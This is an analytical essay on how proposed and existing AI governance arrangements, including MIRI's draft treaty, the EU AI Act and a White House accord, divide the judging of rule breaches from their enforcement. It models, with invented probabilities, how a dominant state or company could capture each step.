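# Separating the judging of safety breaches from their punishment in shared AI arrangements

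## From suspected breach to sanction: the steps and how they are captured

Several research groups have drafted international agreements, including one for the United States and China, that would limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Any such agreement has to settle who decides, on the evidence, whether a member broke a rule (adjudication) and who chooses and carries out the sanction (enforcement). A fused design gives both jobs to one body, while a separate design gives them to different bodies. The usual worry about a fused design is that the dominant party, a member whose resources or exit would decide whether the arrangement survives, could control both adjudication and enforcement by capturing a single body.

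In a hypothetical case, five states agree to cap the size of AI training runs. A training run fits a model to data, using thousands of chips and often taking months. The cap limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. State A owns most of the five states' computing power. A former employee of a company in State A tells State B that the company has trained a model with three times the permitted operations. State A denies it.

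Even the specialist literature covers little of what happens next. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies three components of AI agreements: the rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and the technical means of checking and enforcing compliance. It analyses only the technical means. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in great detail how compliance might be checked, but leaves out which organisation should do the checking and nearly all of the question of punishment.

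### The path of the accusation

The first step is fact-finding, which means gathering evidence of what a party did through inspection, audit or intelligence. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a "Prover" declares how it has used its chips, and a "Verifier" must establish that the declared runs happened as described and that no undeclared runs took place. In State A, inspectors could re-run part of the declared work, compare the data centre's power use with the computation the company claims, tap the traffic between chips, and interview engineers. Much of the hardware for this does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence need less preparation, so an accusation made soon would probably rely on them.

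Inspectors would also start with incomplete knowledge of who owns the chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. The facilities that researchers have located hold only 15 per cent of the total. That figure comes from public sources and a search for large sites only, so a treaty inspectorate should do better. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, but may miss smaller ones.

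Adjudication follows, and it takes judgment as well as measurement. Suppose the company trained one model in two stages, each below the cap. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as one run or two, whether State A is responsible for what a private company did, and how much proof is enough. They also have to decide how to interpret a refusal to give access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a breach, or define it as a breach in its own right.

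If the finding goes against State A, enforcement begins with the choice of sanction. The members might order the company to delete the model, demand that it power down the data centre, suspend chip sales to State A, or take away its vote. Someone must then carry out the sanction. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a monitored facility from a single point. However, that point is inside State A. Alternatively, the other four states could act at their own borders, or the members could rely on chips, installed beforehand, that stop working unless several states supply joint keys.

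The last step is a review of whether the finding and the sanction should stand, prompted by an appeal from State A, new evidence, or the company's deletion of the model. The timing of the review matters as much as its outcome, because if an appeal suspends the sanction, a party that expects to lose still gains months of use from the model.

### How a dominant party captures a step

A body is captured when it decides as one party wishes instead of as the rules require. State A can use a captured body to shield a party that broke the rules from punishment, typically State A itself or an ally, or to impose a wrongful sanction on a party that did not break them, such as State C, a rival whose AI industry State A would like to slow down.

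State A can begin capturing the process years before any accusation. It can use its influence over appointments to seat adjudicators who share its outlook, and to block a second term for any who turn out not to. If it pays the largest share of the budget, it can pay late, or fund the secretariat generously and the inspectorate poorly. Neither method requires State A to give instructions in a particular case, because officials who know who will decide on their next contract can infer what it wants.

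Control of evidence works differently, because it can keep even an honest judge from reaching the right finding. State A hosts the data centres, issues the inspectors' visas and has jurisdiction over the engineers who know what happened, so it can limit the evidence against itself. It can also accuse State C based on intelligence that it declines to show in full. Baker and colleagues list a drawback of national intelligence: it is "harder for third parties to verify". A large state will usually have more of this intelligence than its partners.

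A veto in the enforcing body is the most open method. It lets State A stop a sanction against itself, but it cannot alone produce a sanction against State C. Refusing to carry out a sanction also tends to protect State A rather than harm others. If State A's own regulator must carry out the shutdown, it can shield the company by doing nothing. State A can use refusal against others only if it is the only member able to carry out sanctions, because it can then choose which ones to carry out.

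The threat of exit affects every step at once. If State A leaves, the cap no longer covers most of the computing power it was meant to cover, and the other four states know this even if State A never says so. Inspectors may soften a report, and adjudicators may find the evidence just short of sufficient, because they sincerely want to save the agreement. This is probably the hardest form of capture to prove, since it need not leave any written record.

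### How AI computing power is divided

The strength of a threat to exit depends on how much computing power the dominant party would take with it. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. According to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the estimate relies on customs records and on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. China's share is about 18 per cent by number of chips but about 10 per cent by computing power, since Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips. The American share is growing, and the United States received 78 per cent of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. India, a smaller member, has 1.6 per cent of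 the world total, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

Other measures give similar results. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) puts the United States' share of AI data centres' electrical capacity at 67 per cent in 2024, rising to 73 per cent by 2030 if companies build what they have announced. The gap looks wider still between single sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

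Estimates of China's computing power are somewhat uncertain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate would make up about a third of the country's computing power. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, that puts China ahead of the United States, with 39 per cent of "intelligent computing capacity" to 31 per cent. That category may well include hardware that Epoch AI leaves out. On either count, a cap on training runs would mean little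 if the United States left the agreement. On the Chinese count, it would also mean little if China left, so the agreement would have two dominant parties.

An arrangement among companies would face the same imbalance. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

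### What two bodies change: an illustration

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what a separate design can be expected to do. Suppose State A captures any given body with probability 0.2, a captured body does what State A wants, and any other body examines the evidence for itself and follows the rules.

A fused design has one body to capture. State A has a 0.2 probability of escaping punishment if it broke the cap, and the same probability of getting an innocent State C punished if it wants to.

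If the tasks are split between two bodies that are captured independently, State A needs both a false finding from the adjudicating body and a willing enforcing body to punish State C. The probability of getting both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a fifth of the risk under the fused design. To escape punishment itself, however, State A needs only one of the two bodies. It fails only if both resist capture, so its probability of success is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, nearly double the fused figure.

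The probabilities of wrongful sanction and shielding add up to 0.4 in both designs, and the totals match for any probability of capture *p*. With separation, wrongful sanction has probability *p*² and shielding 2*p* − *p*², which sum to 2*p*, as in the fused design. Separation therefore makes wrongful sanction less likely and shielding more likely by the same amount. If State A wants the wrong outcome in every case, separation yields fewer errors only when fewer than half of the accused are guilty. If the members regard an unpunished breach as three times as harmful as a wrongful sanction, the break-even point drops to a quarter. The appropriate multiple may be higher than three for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

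The figure of 0.04 also assumes that the enforcing body assesses findings independently. If it treats every finding as binding, capturing the adjudicating body is enough to get State C punished, and wrongful sanction goes back up to 0.2 while shielding stays at 0.36. Separation is then worse than the fused design on shielding and no better on wrongful sanction. So the enforcing body needs some power to reject bad findings, but a dominant party would use that same power to shield itself.

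The default rule determines whether the sanction applies after a finding if the enforcing body cannot agree. This rule matters a great deal because enforcing bodies are often committees, where a dominant party may be able to block a decision without being able to dictate one. Suppose that State A still has a 0.2 probability of capturing the enforcing body, but that capture gives it only the power to block.

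| Design | Shielding | Wrongful sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Fused | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Separate, State A can dictate the enforcing body's decision | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Separate, State A can only block; no agreement means no sanction | 0.36 | 0 |
| Separate, State A can only block; no agreement means the sanction applies | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If deadlock means no sanction, State A can escape by blocking, but it can never get State C punished, because that requires an agreement it cannot force. If deadlock means the sanction applies, blocking does not help State A after an honest finding, so it has to capture the adjudicating body to escape. State C is then at risk only if State A captures the adjudicating body and also stops the enforcing body from lifting the sanction. Applying the sanction by default is the only arrangement in the table that improves on the fused design without giving anything up. But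 if State A can assemble an agreement to waive the sanction, shielding returns to 0.36 whatever the default. A sanction that is automatic on paper also needs someone to carry it out.

All the figures for separate designs assume independence, which is the easiest assumption to break. Suppose State A appoints the members of both bodies, and its appointees are either loyal in both or loyal in neither. It then captures both bodies with probability 0.2 and neither with probability 0.8, so shielding and wrongful sanction each have probability 0.2, as they would with a single body. Between independence and this case, if *c* is the probability that State A captures both, wrongful sanction has probability *c* and shielding 0.4 − *c*, so the innocent lose protection as *c* rises.

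Separate appointments do not guarantee a low *c*, because both bodies may draw on the same budget, will face the same threat to leave the arrangement, and will usually read the same file. If State A has a further 0.2 chance of controlling the fact-finding, and both bodies must accept the inspectors' findings, the probability of a wrongful sanction rises from 0.04 to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.23.

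## Draft AI treaties: who would judge and who would punish

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a treaty of fifteen articles and explains the reasoning in a commentary. Under the treaty, a council that starts with two states would decide both whether a member broke the rules and what to do about it.

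The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so. It uses the term for AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The main rule prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. Under Article II, if a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, members must assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, so a judge would not need proof of what it intended.

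### Article III: a council of two

The agreement has two organs. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, monitors training and collects information, while the Executive Council sets policy. The Council's first members are the United States and China, and it can admit more.

The technical body has little independence from the Council. The Council appoints the body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General early. Only Council members pay for the regular budget, in shares that the Council sets. Each Council member can also veto any of the technical body's decisions.

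The Council needs consensus for any "proactive" decision, so China, for example, could not dismiss a Director-General who had embarrassed it unless the United States agreed. But China could refuse a second term or hold up the next budget on its own, since both need its consent. A Director-General who hopes to serve eight years therefore has to satisfy both governments, either of which may one day be accused of a breach.

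The Director-General can act before the Council in one way, by immediately changing the computing thresholds or the boundaries of forbidden research if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless every Council member accepts it. This power matters because whoever sets the threshold partly decides who is guilty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for international agreements and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so a developer could comply with one and exceed another ten-thousandfold. The lowest figure comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which would have all member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. That is slower than leaving the decision to an official, but harder for one or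 two governments to control.

In MIRI's draft, states outside the Council have much less influence. The Council may invite them to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. They can recommend amendments, but these take effect only if every Council member agrees. If the other members later wanted an independent court, the United States and China could each block it.

### Who controls the evidence

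The United States and China would each carry out their own verification, using their intelligence services. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both countries, unfiltered, so neither can keep declared information from the other, but it has no such duty to other members.

Training runs between the two thresholds need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, whatever country it is in. Either inspector can stop a run by refusing, whereas disagreement in the Council blocks a sanction. An American inspector could therefore hold up an otherwise permissible run in India or China even if nobody had found a breach. This would affect the developer much as a wrongful sanction would, although the draft classes it as a refusal of permission.

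If a member suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call, but no member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so the accused power can block the inspection in the Council or object to the inspectors. The technical body would work with members to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should reduce objections to individuals, but nothing comparable limits the Council veto.

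Some evidence would still be available. Members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, and they must protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. So if the United States blocked an inspection of its own data centre, China might still have satellite images and an engineer's testimony, but it would be hard to get anyone to rule on that evidence.

### Article XI: from complaint to sanction

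Any member can open a case by notifying the member it suspects and informing the Director-General and the Council. The suspected member must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for much of this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council may then tell the technical body to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

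Once the Council finds a violation, it has several options:

- require additional monitoring or restrictions on AI activities
- require the member to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend that members take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage by cyber operation, seizure of chips and military strikes

The draft gives the Council no forces of its own, so the offender has to hand over the hardware, and other governments have to impose the sanctions or launch the operation. The Council therefore both judges the breach and chooses the penalty, but relies on states to carry it out.

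The deadlines cover only the first exchange between accuser and accused. Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's ruling, although Scher and colleagues defend the fast timetable because they hope members will wait for a ruling before using force. An accused member could answer on the fifth day and then prolong the technical sessions for months.

### When the United States or China is the accused

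Suppose American intelligence discovers that a Chinese company has trained a model with three times the permitted number of operations. China acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and denies it on the fifth day, and the United States asks the Council for a ruling. China is one of the Council's two members. Under Article III a proposal fails without consensus, so both the finding and any sanction need China's agreement. The United States could block a case brought by China in the same way.

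The articles on the Council, on disputes and on Protective Actions contain no provision for recusal, the rule that judges step aside from cases in which they have an interest. Article II does not define a "proactive" decision, so a lawyer could argue that a ruling on a complaint is reactive and needs no consensus, but the draft gives no other voting rule for such a ruling. Recusal would also work badly in a council of two, because the only judge left would be the accuser. If China were accused and stepped aside, it could not veto the ruling, and the United States could convict it alone. For recusal to help, the Council would need several members who are neither accuser nor accused.

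So the Council can hardly sanction one of its own members, whether or not the sanction is deserved. When the accused is a third state, both powers must agree to punish it. If each disregards the evidence with probability 0.2, independently of the other, the probability is 0.04 for wrongful sanction and 0.36 for shielding, the same as for two separate bodies in the earlier illustration. A consensus rule inside one body can therefore have the same effect as a second body, provided that the two powers do not trade favours.

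Admitting more members with vetoes would further reduce the risk to an innocent third state, but it would also make a guilty one more likely to escape. With five members and the same assumptions, the risk falls to about 0.0003 and the probability of escape rises to 0.67. Each new Council member could also veto findings against itself.

### Article XII: acting first and reviewing later

Even in a deadlock, Article XII allows any member to take Protective Actions on its own authority. The member must have credible evidence that someone is conducting, or is about to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. It must publicly state its targets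 and the conditions under which it will stop.

Article II makes the first condition easier to meet by presuming that any unauthorised run above the cap is aimed at building superintelligence. The state that wants to use force needs credible evidence only of such a run, and it decides, at least at first, whether the evidence is credible enough.

The Council reviews a Protective Action afterwards and can impose the Article XI sanctions if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. If the United States had disabled a Chinese data centre, that finding would need American consent. China could also block a finding that the attack was justified. The members promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that meet the requirements, but after a deadlocked review the Council would not have ruled on whether this one did. China could then claim that it was free to retaliate,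 and the United States could dispute that.

It is also unclear who could make the United States end a Protective Action. An action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. If the technical body issues the certificate, the United States may be able to veto it, since each Council member can veto that body's decisions. An action also ends if the hardware is verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or if the acting state judges that the threat has passed.

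Article XII also lets a dominant party punish a rival, which it could not do with a veto alone. State A in the earlier example could attack State C's data centre on disputed evidence and then block the review. Article XII gives every member the same legal right, but few have the means to use it against a great power, so in practice it would let the strongest members bypass the Council.

The draft is stricter about withdrawal. A member that withdraws must give twelve months' notice, give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time, and remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. These terms would make withdrawal unattractive to a weaker state but would do less to restrain the United States, because the other members would have to be willing to enforce them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to deter in practice and mention stronger methods, including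 chips that need approval from several states to keep working.

### Why the drafters chose this design

The structure is meant mainly to secure participation. Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China indispensable to any agreement and expect powerful states to join only if it serves their security and economic interests. They also expect both countries to insist on their own verification. In their view, the structure reflects power the two countries already have and requires them to give up as little autonomy as possible.

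This is a good argument for letting each of them veto new obligations, but a weaker one for letting each veto findings about its own conduct. A state may refuse to join if foreigners can order it to surrender its chips, yet tolerate a panel that can only publish a conclusion. The Council would still decide on sanctions, but the panel's published conclusion would make an obstructive veto embarrassing. Article XIII of the draft comes close to this by letting the technical body publish detailed information if the Director-General thinks doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. However, that article concerns tests of AI models, and Council members could presumably block publication using their general veto over the technical body's decisions.

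Scher and colleagues' other reason is speed. With fewer parties to consult, the Council can change the agreement faster, and a quick ruling might persuade a frightened government not to attack first. But consensus is a slow way to decide a contested case, even on a small council. A panel of three technical judges with a one-week deadline would probably rule sooner than two rival governments with no deadline. Scher and colleagues also concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it believes its security is at stake. An independent judge could not stop that state either, but a prompt finding might affect whether other governments help the attacker.

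*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has one body both judge and punish violations, without giving any member a veto. It appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its articles on disputes and Protective Actions are nearly identical to those in MIRI's draft, with the same deadlines of 36 hours and five days. However, its Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten that all the parties elect for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve an inspection, find a violation or choose a sanction.

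Under these rules China or the United States could lose a vote. If all 15 members voted, an accused power would need seven others to vote with it or abstain to escape. It could try to win those votes with aid or threats, but that is harder and more visible than refusing consent. The same majority could also wrongly punish a great power, which is presumably one reason a great power might not join. This draft has no recusal rule either, though the accused's own vote matters much less among 15 members.

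The two drafts also treat evidence differently. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the international agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it concludes that a run violates the treaty. It must then give every member enough information to judge the matter independently. All members pay for the agency, on a scale based on the United Nations' own. A small state would therefore have both the evidence and a share in the funding, neither of which MIRI's draft guarantees. The same body still judges violations and chooses sanctions, so anyone who could assemble a majority would control both.

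### Designs that divide the tasks

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors for the campaign group ControlAI, includes an international tribunal. The plan calls for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years through institutions that can survive rivalry between great powers, and it favors a coordinated response over one imposed by a single state. A tribunal fits that aim better than a council of rivals because its judges need not represent the accuser or the accused, but it would still need someone to act on its rulings.

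A reader who commented on the plan's announcement raised this difficulty for the emergency shutdown of an AI system. A computing provider or developer that holds the switch has a financial reason to hesitate. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. As under Article XII, enforcement would come before adjudication, but the regulator would not judge its own decision. This order suits reversible sanctions best, because damages could compensate a company for a lost week of computing but would be a poor remedy for a state that had lost a data centre to an air strike.

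The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, divides the work among more bodies. It suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency that sets standards and monitors implementation, a joint research laboratory, and an adjudication mechanism for disputes. The agency would find the facts, and the adjudication mechanism would judge whether there had been a breach. The council would most naturally choose the sanction, since it makes the key political decisions. As in the earlier illustration, much would depend on what happened if the council could not agree.

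An independent judge could also rule on breaches by the joint laboratory, which is the arrangement's own institution. Under this plan, only the laboratory may develop very high-risk AI, and nobody may develop AI that poses an extreme risk until adequate safety measures exist. If the laboratory broke that ban, a council that had approved its programme, and whose members expected to share its benefits, would have more reasons to excuse the breach than a separate adjudicator would.

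A dispute mechanism also works only if someone is willing to bring a case. A small state that depends on American chips might keep quiet about an American breach, and the judge would never hear of it. If the monitoring agency could bring cases itself, no member would have to risk retaliation by complaining. But states would then have more reason to try to control the agency through its appointments and budget.

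In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international body periodically decides whether a state meets the common standards instead of judging particular breaches. Other states restrict trade with states that lack a certificate. The certifying body never chooses or carries out a punishment. Because the certificate concerns the state's oversight, it matters little whether a company or its government was to blame for a forbidden training run.

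How well this would restrain a dominant party depends on whether certificates expire or last until the body withdraws them. If they expire, a deadlock over renewal leaves the accused state without one, whereas a deadlock over withdrawal lets it keep the one it has. Trade restrictions are a further problem because most of the world's AI computing power is American. A government that stopped trading with the United States over a lost certificate would hurt its own companies, so each government would prefer that others do it. With many states carrying out the sanction, State A cannot stop it by capturing one body, but it can offer exemptions and favourable terms to one government after another.

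### Safety institutes and a Chinese proposal

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and governance if they used more than a certain amount of training computation. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is a fused design, because the same network of national bodies would oversee the fact-finding, judge the results and choose the remedy.

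Most of these institutes belong to national governments, so it would matter a great deal who sits on the panel. If the American institute alone ruled on American developers, the United States would be judging its own companies. If institutes from several other countries decided, the United States would lose that control and might withhold access or leave. Scholefield and colleagues include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union in their list of jurisdictions with such institutes, but not China. China would have to contribute a body of its own for the network to cover both leading AI powers.

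The judgement would also be harder than under a simple cap on computation. An inspector can in principle count operations, but there is no agreed measure of unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's results considerably, and that the UK's institute does not think evaluations can yet certify a system as safe. They also cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is different from helping a novice make a weapon.

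When the evidence leaves judges this unsure, the burden of proof can decide the case. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to give positive evidence of safety. Under Righetti's assumption, a judge who wants to protect a dominant party can always call the evidence of danger insufficient. Requiring developers to prove safety removes that excuse, but it lets a judge who wants to harm a rival reject the rival's proof.

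In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. An author on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, calls China the first major power to formally propose such an institution. The author has sketched their own design for it, in which a treaty would give the organisation authority to harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance, help transfer technology and keep concentrated AI capabilities from undermining global stability. After comparing four organisational models, the author prefers a body of governments in which experts and civil society also take part.

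Such an organisation would establish facts through monitoring. Whether its findings could lead to sanctions is a separate decision. China's rivals would probably look first at who appointed the inspectors. The United States and China would have the same reason to distrust a secretariat led by the other. A judge outside both governments would help only if neither government controlled the appointments.

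The table compares six of these procedures. "Probably" marks an inference from the bodies' general roles.

| Procedure | Finds the facts | Judges | Chooses the sanction | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article XI | Technical body, United States and China | Executive Council, by consensus | Executive Council, by consensus | The offender and other members |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | The acting state | The acting state, with Council review afterwards | The acting state | The acting state |
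| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article XI | International agency and members' intelligence services | Council of 15, by majority | Council of 15, by majority | The offender and other members |
| *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | Monitoring agency | Adjudication mechanism | Probably the political council | Probably member states |
| Jurisdictional certification | Certifying body | Certifying body | Trading states | Trading states |
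| Conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues | Auditors under the network of safety institutes | Network of safety institutes | Network of safety institutes | Probably the developer and its home government |

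## AI rules and accords already in operation

Two arrangements for general-purpose AI are further along than any draft treaty. The European Union has a binding law, and since 2 August 2026 its executive, the European Commission, has been able to fine developers who break it. In the United States, six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Both apply to companies rather than states, so the party able to weaken them is either a large developer or the government that protects it.

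### The EU AI Act: one body investigates, judges and fines

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce the risks, document safety tests and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty.

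The AI Office, which supervises these models, is part of the European Commission, which set it up within its own organisation rather than as a separate agency. The Act's definitions, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* page, treat every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

The European Commission can start by asking a developer for documents, and can then test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves) and as much access as the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot see what the testers are trying. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data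 centres.

The Commission may hire outside experts to run the tests. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object in writing to an expert. These rules protect the evidence from the industry's influence more than from the Commission's, because the Commission selects the experts and rules on the objections.

If the tests or documents reveal a problem, the Commission can require changes. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lists measures that range from ordinary compliance to withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission and the provider may first hold a "structured dialogue", and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue legally binding.

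The last stage is a fine. Under Article 101, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can see the Commission's file, though only the developer's outside lawyers and experts can see some of the documents. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach but no one has fully examined it.

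The Commission finds the facts, judges the breach and chooses the sanction. This design is more fused than most because even fact-finding belongs to the same institution.

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page describes the role of the panel's 60 independent experts as advisory, but the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), may close it without taking any measures. The panel therefore cannot force the Commission to open a case, though it can make it harder for the Commission to claim that it did not know about a risk.

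### What the Court of Justice can correct

The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101. It has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, which means that it can replace the Commission's figure with its own instead of merely sending the decision back. (When the Commission accuses a member state instead of a company, only the Court can impose the fine.)

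The Court's review protects innocent companies much better than it prevents the shielding of guilty ones. If a foreign government captured the Commission but not the Court, the Court would overturn a fine on an innocent rival, provided that the rival appealed and the Court followed the rules. But the government could still get a guilty company spared, because there would be no fine for the Court to review. The Court's power to increase a fine hardly changes this, because a company that received a token fine would have little reason to appeal.

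Complainants may be able to close part of this gap. The Commission must issue a formal decision when it closes proceedings. If the case began with a complaint from a downstream provider (a firm that builds products on someone else's model), the Commission must let that firm comment before it decides. Complainants in EU competition cases have long challenged such decisions in court, and those under the AI Act may try to do the same. This would help less where the Commission never opened proceedings.

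The United States is the government most likely to apply pressure, because most of the leading developers are based there. As a non-member, it cannot threaten to leave the EU, but it can retaliate through trade. The Commission both decides on fines and runs the EU's trade policy, so it has to deal with any tariffs that follow a fine. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission had announced that fine despite earlier criticism from his administration, so American pressure does not always work. But a separate adjudicator with no responsibility for trade would have less to lose by ignoring such pressure.

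The Commission also has limited staff. In its AI Office, 40 of 140 staff members work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A small team has to rely on what developers tell it, so a developer has some control over the evidence even without capturing any officials.

### The White House Accord: the company hires its own auditor

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

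The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Three of the four layers are inside the company, and the company also chooses and pays the auditor. The National Law Review points out that the accord has no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and no requirement to publish the results. The accord assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, sets no penalty, and leaves open what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

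In the terms used for treaties, the auditor does part of the fact-finding, while the board committee judges the results and decides on the remedy. The directors on the committee already have a duty to look after the company's interests, so the company does not need to capture the committee in secret. They may still act firmly, since a serious accident could ruin the company, but they have much less reason to when the company would gain from a risk and other people would bear most of the harm.

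A large company has little need to threaten to leave such an agreement, since it loses nothing by staying out. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates. CNA reports the White House's account of what they agreed:

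| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Each company is due to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may begin work with no agreed standard to apply. If the company then writes the standard while already paying the auditor, it can choose one it expects to meet. The dates include no deadline for an auditor's first report.

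The accord could be strengthened by having the auditors report to a federal agency as well as to the board. The company could then no longer keep a bad report to itself, though it might still look for a more lenient auditor the following year. To prevent that, the agency would have to appoint the auditors or approve any change of auditor. It would also need a rule to apply and a penalty to impose, or it would learn of more breaches without being able to punish them. The accord leaves room for this, since its text suggests that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". According to the National Law Review, Congress could require independent assessments and let regulators set the standards for auditors' independence and reporting.

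Trump has said that he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he has not explained how it would work. If the president appoints and dismisses its members, the committee would be independent of the companies but not of the government, which wants American firms to lead the world in AI.

### State laws in America

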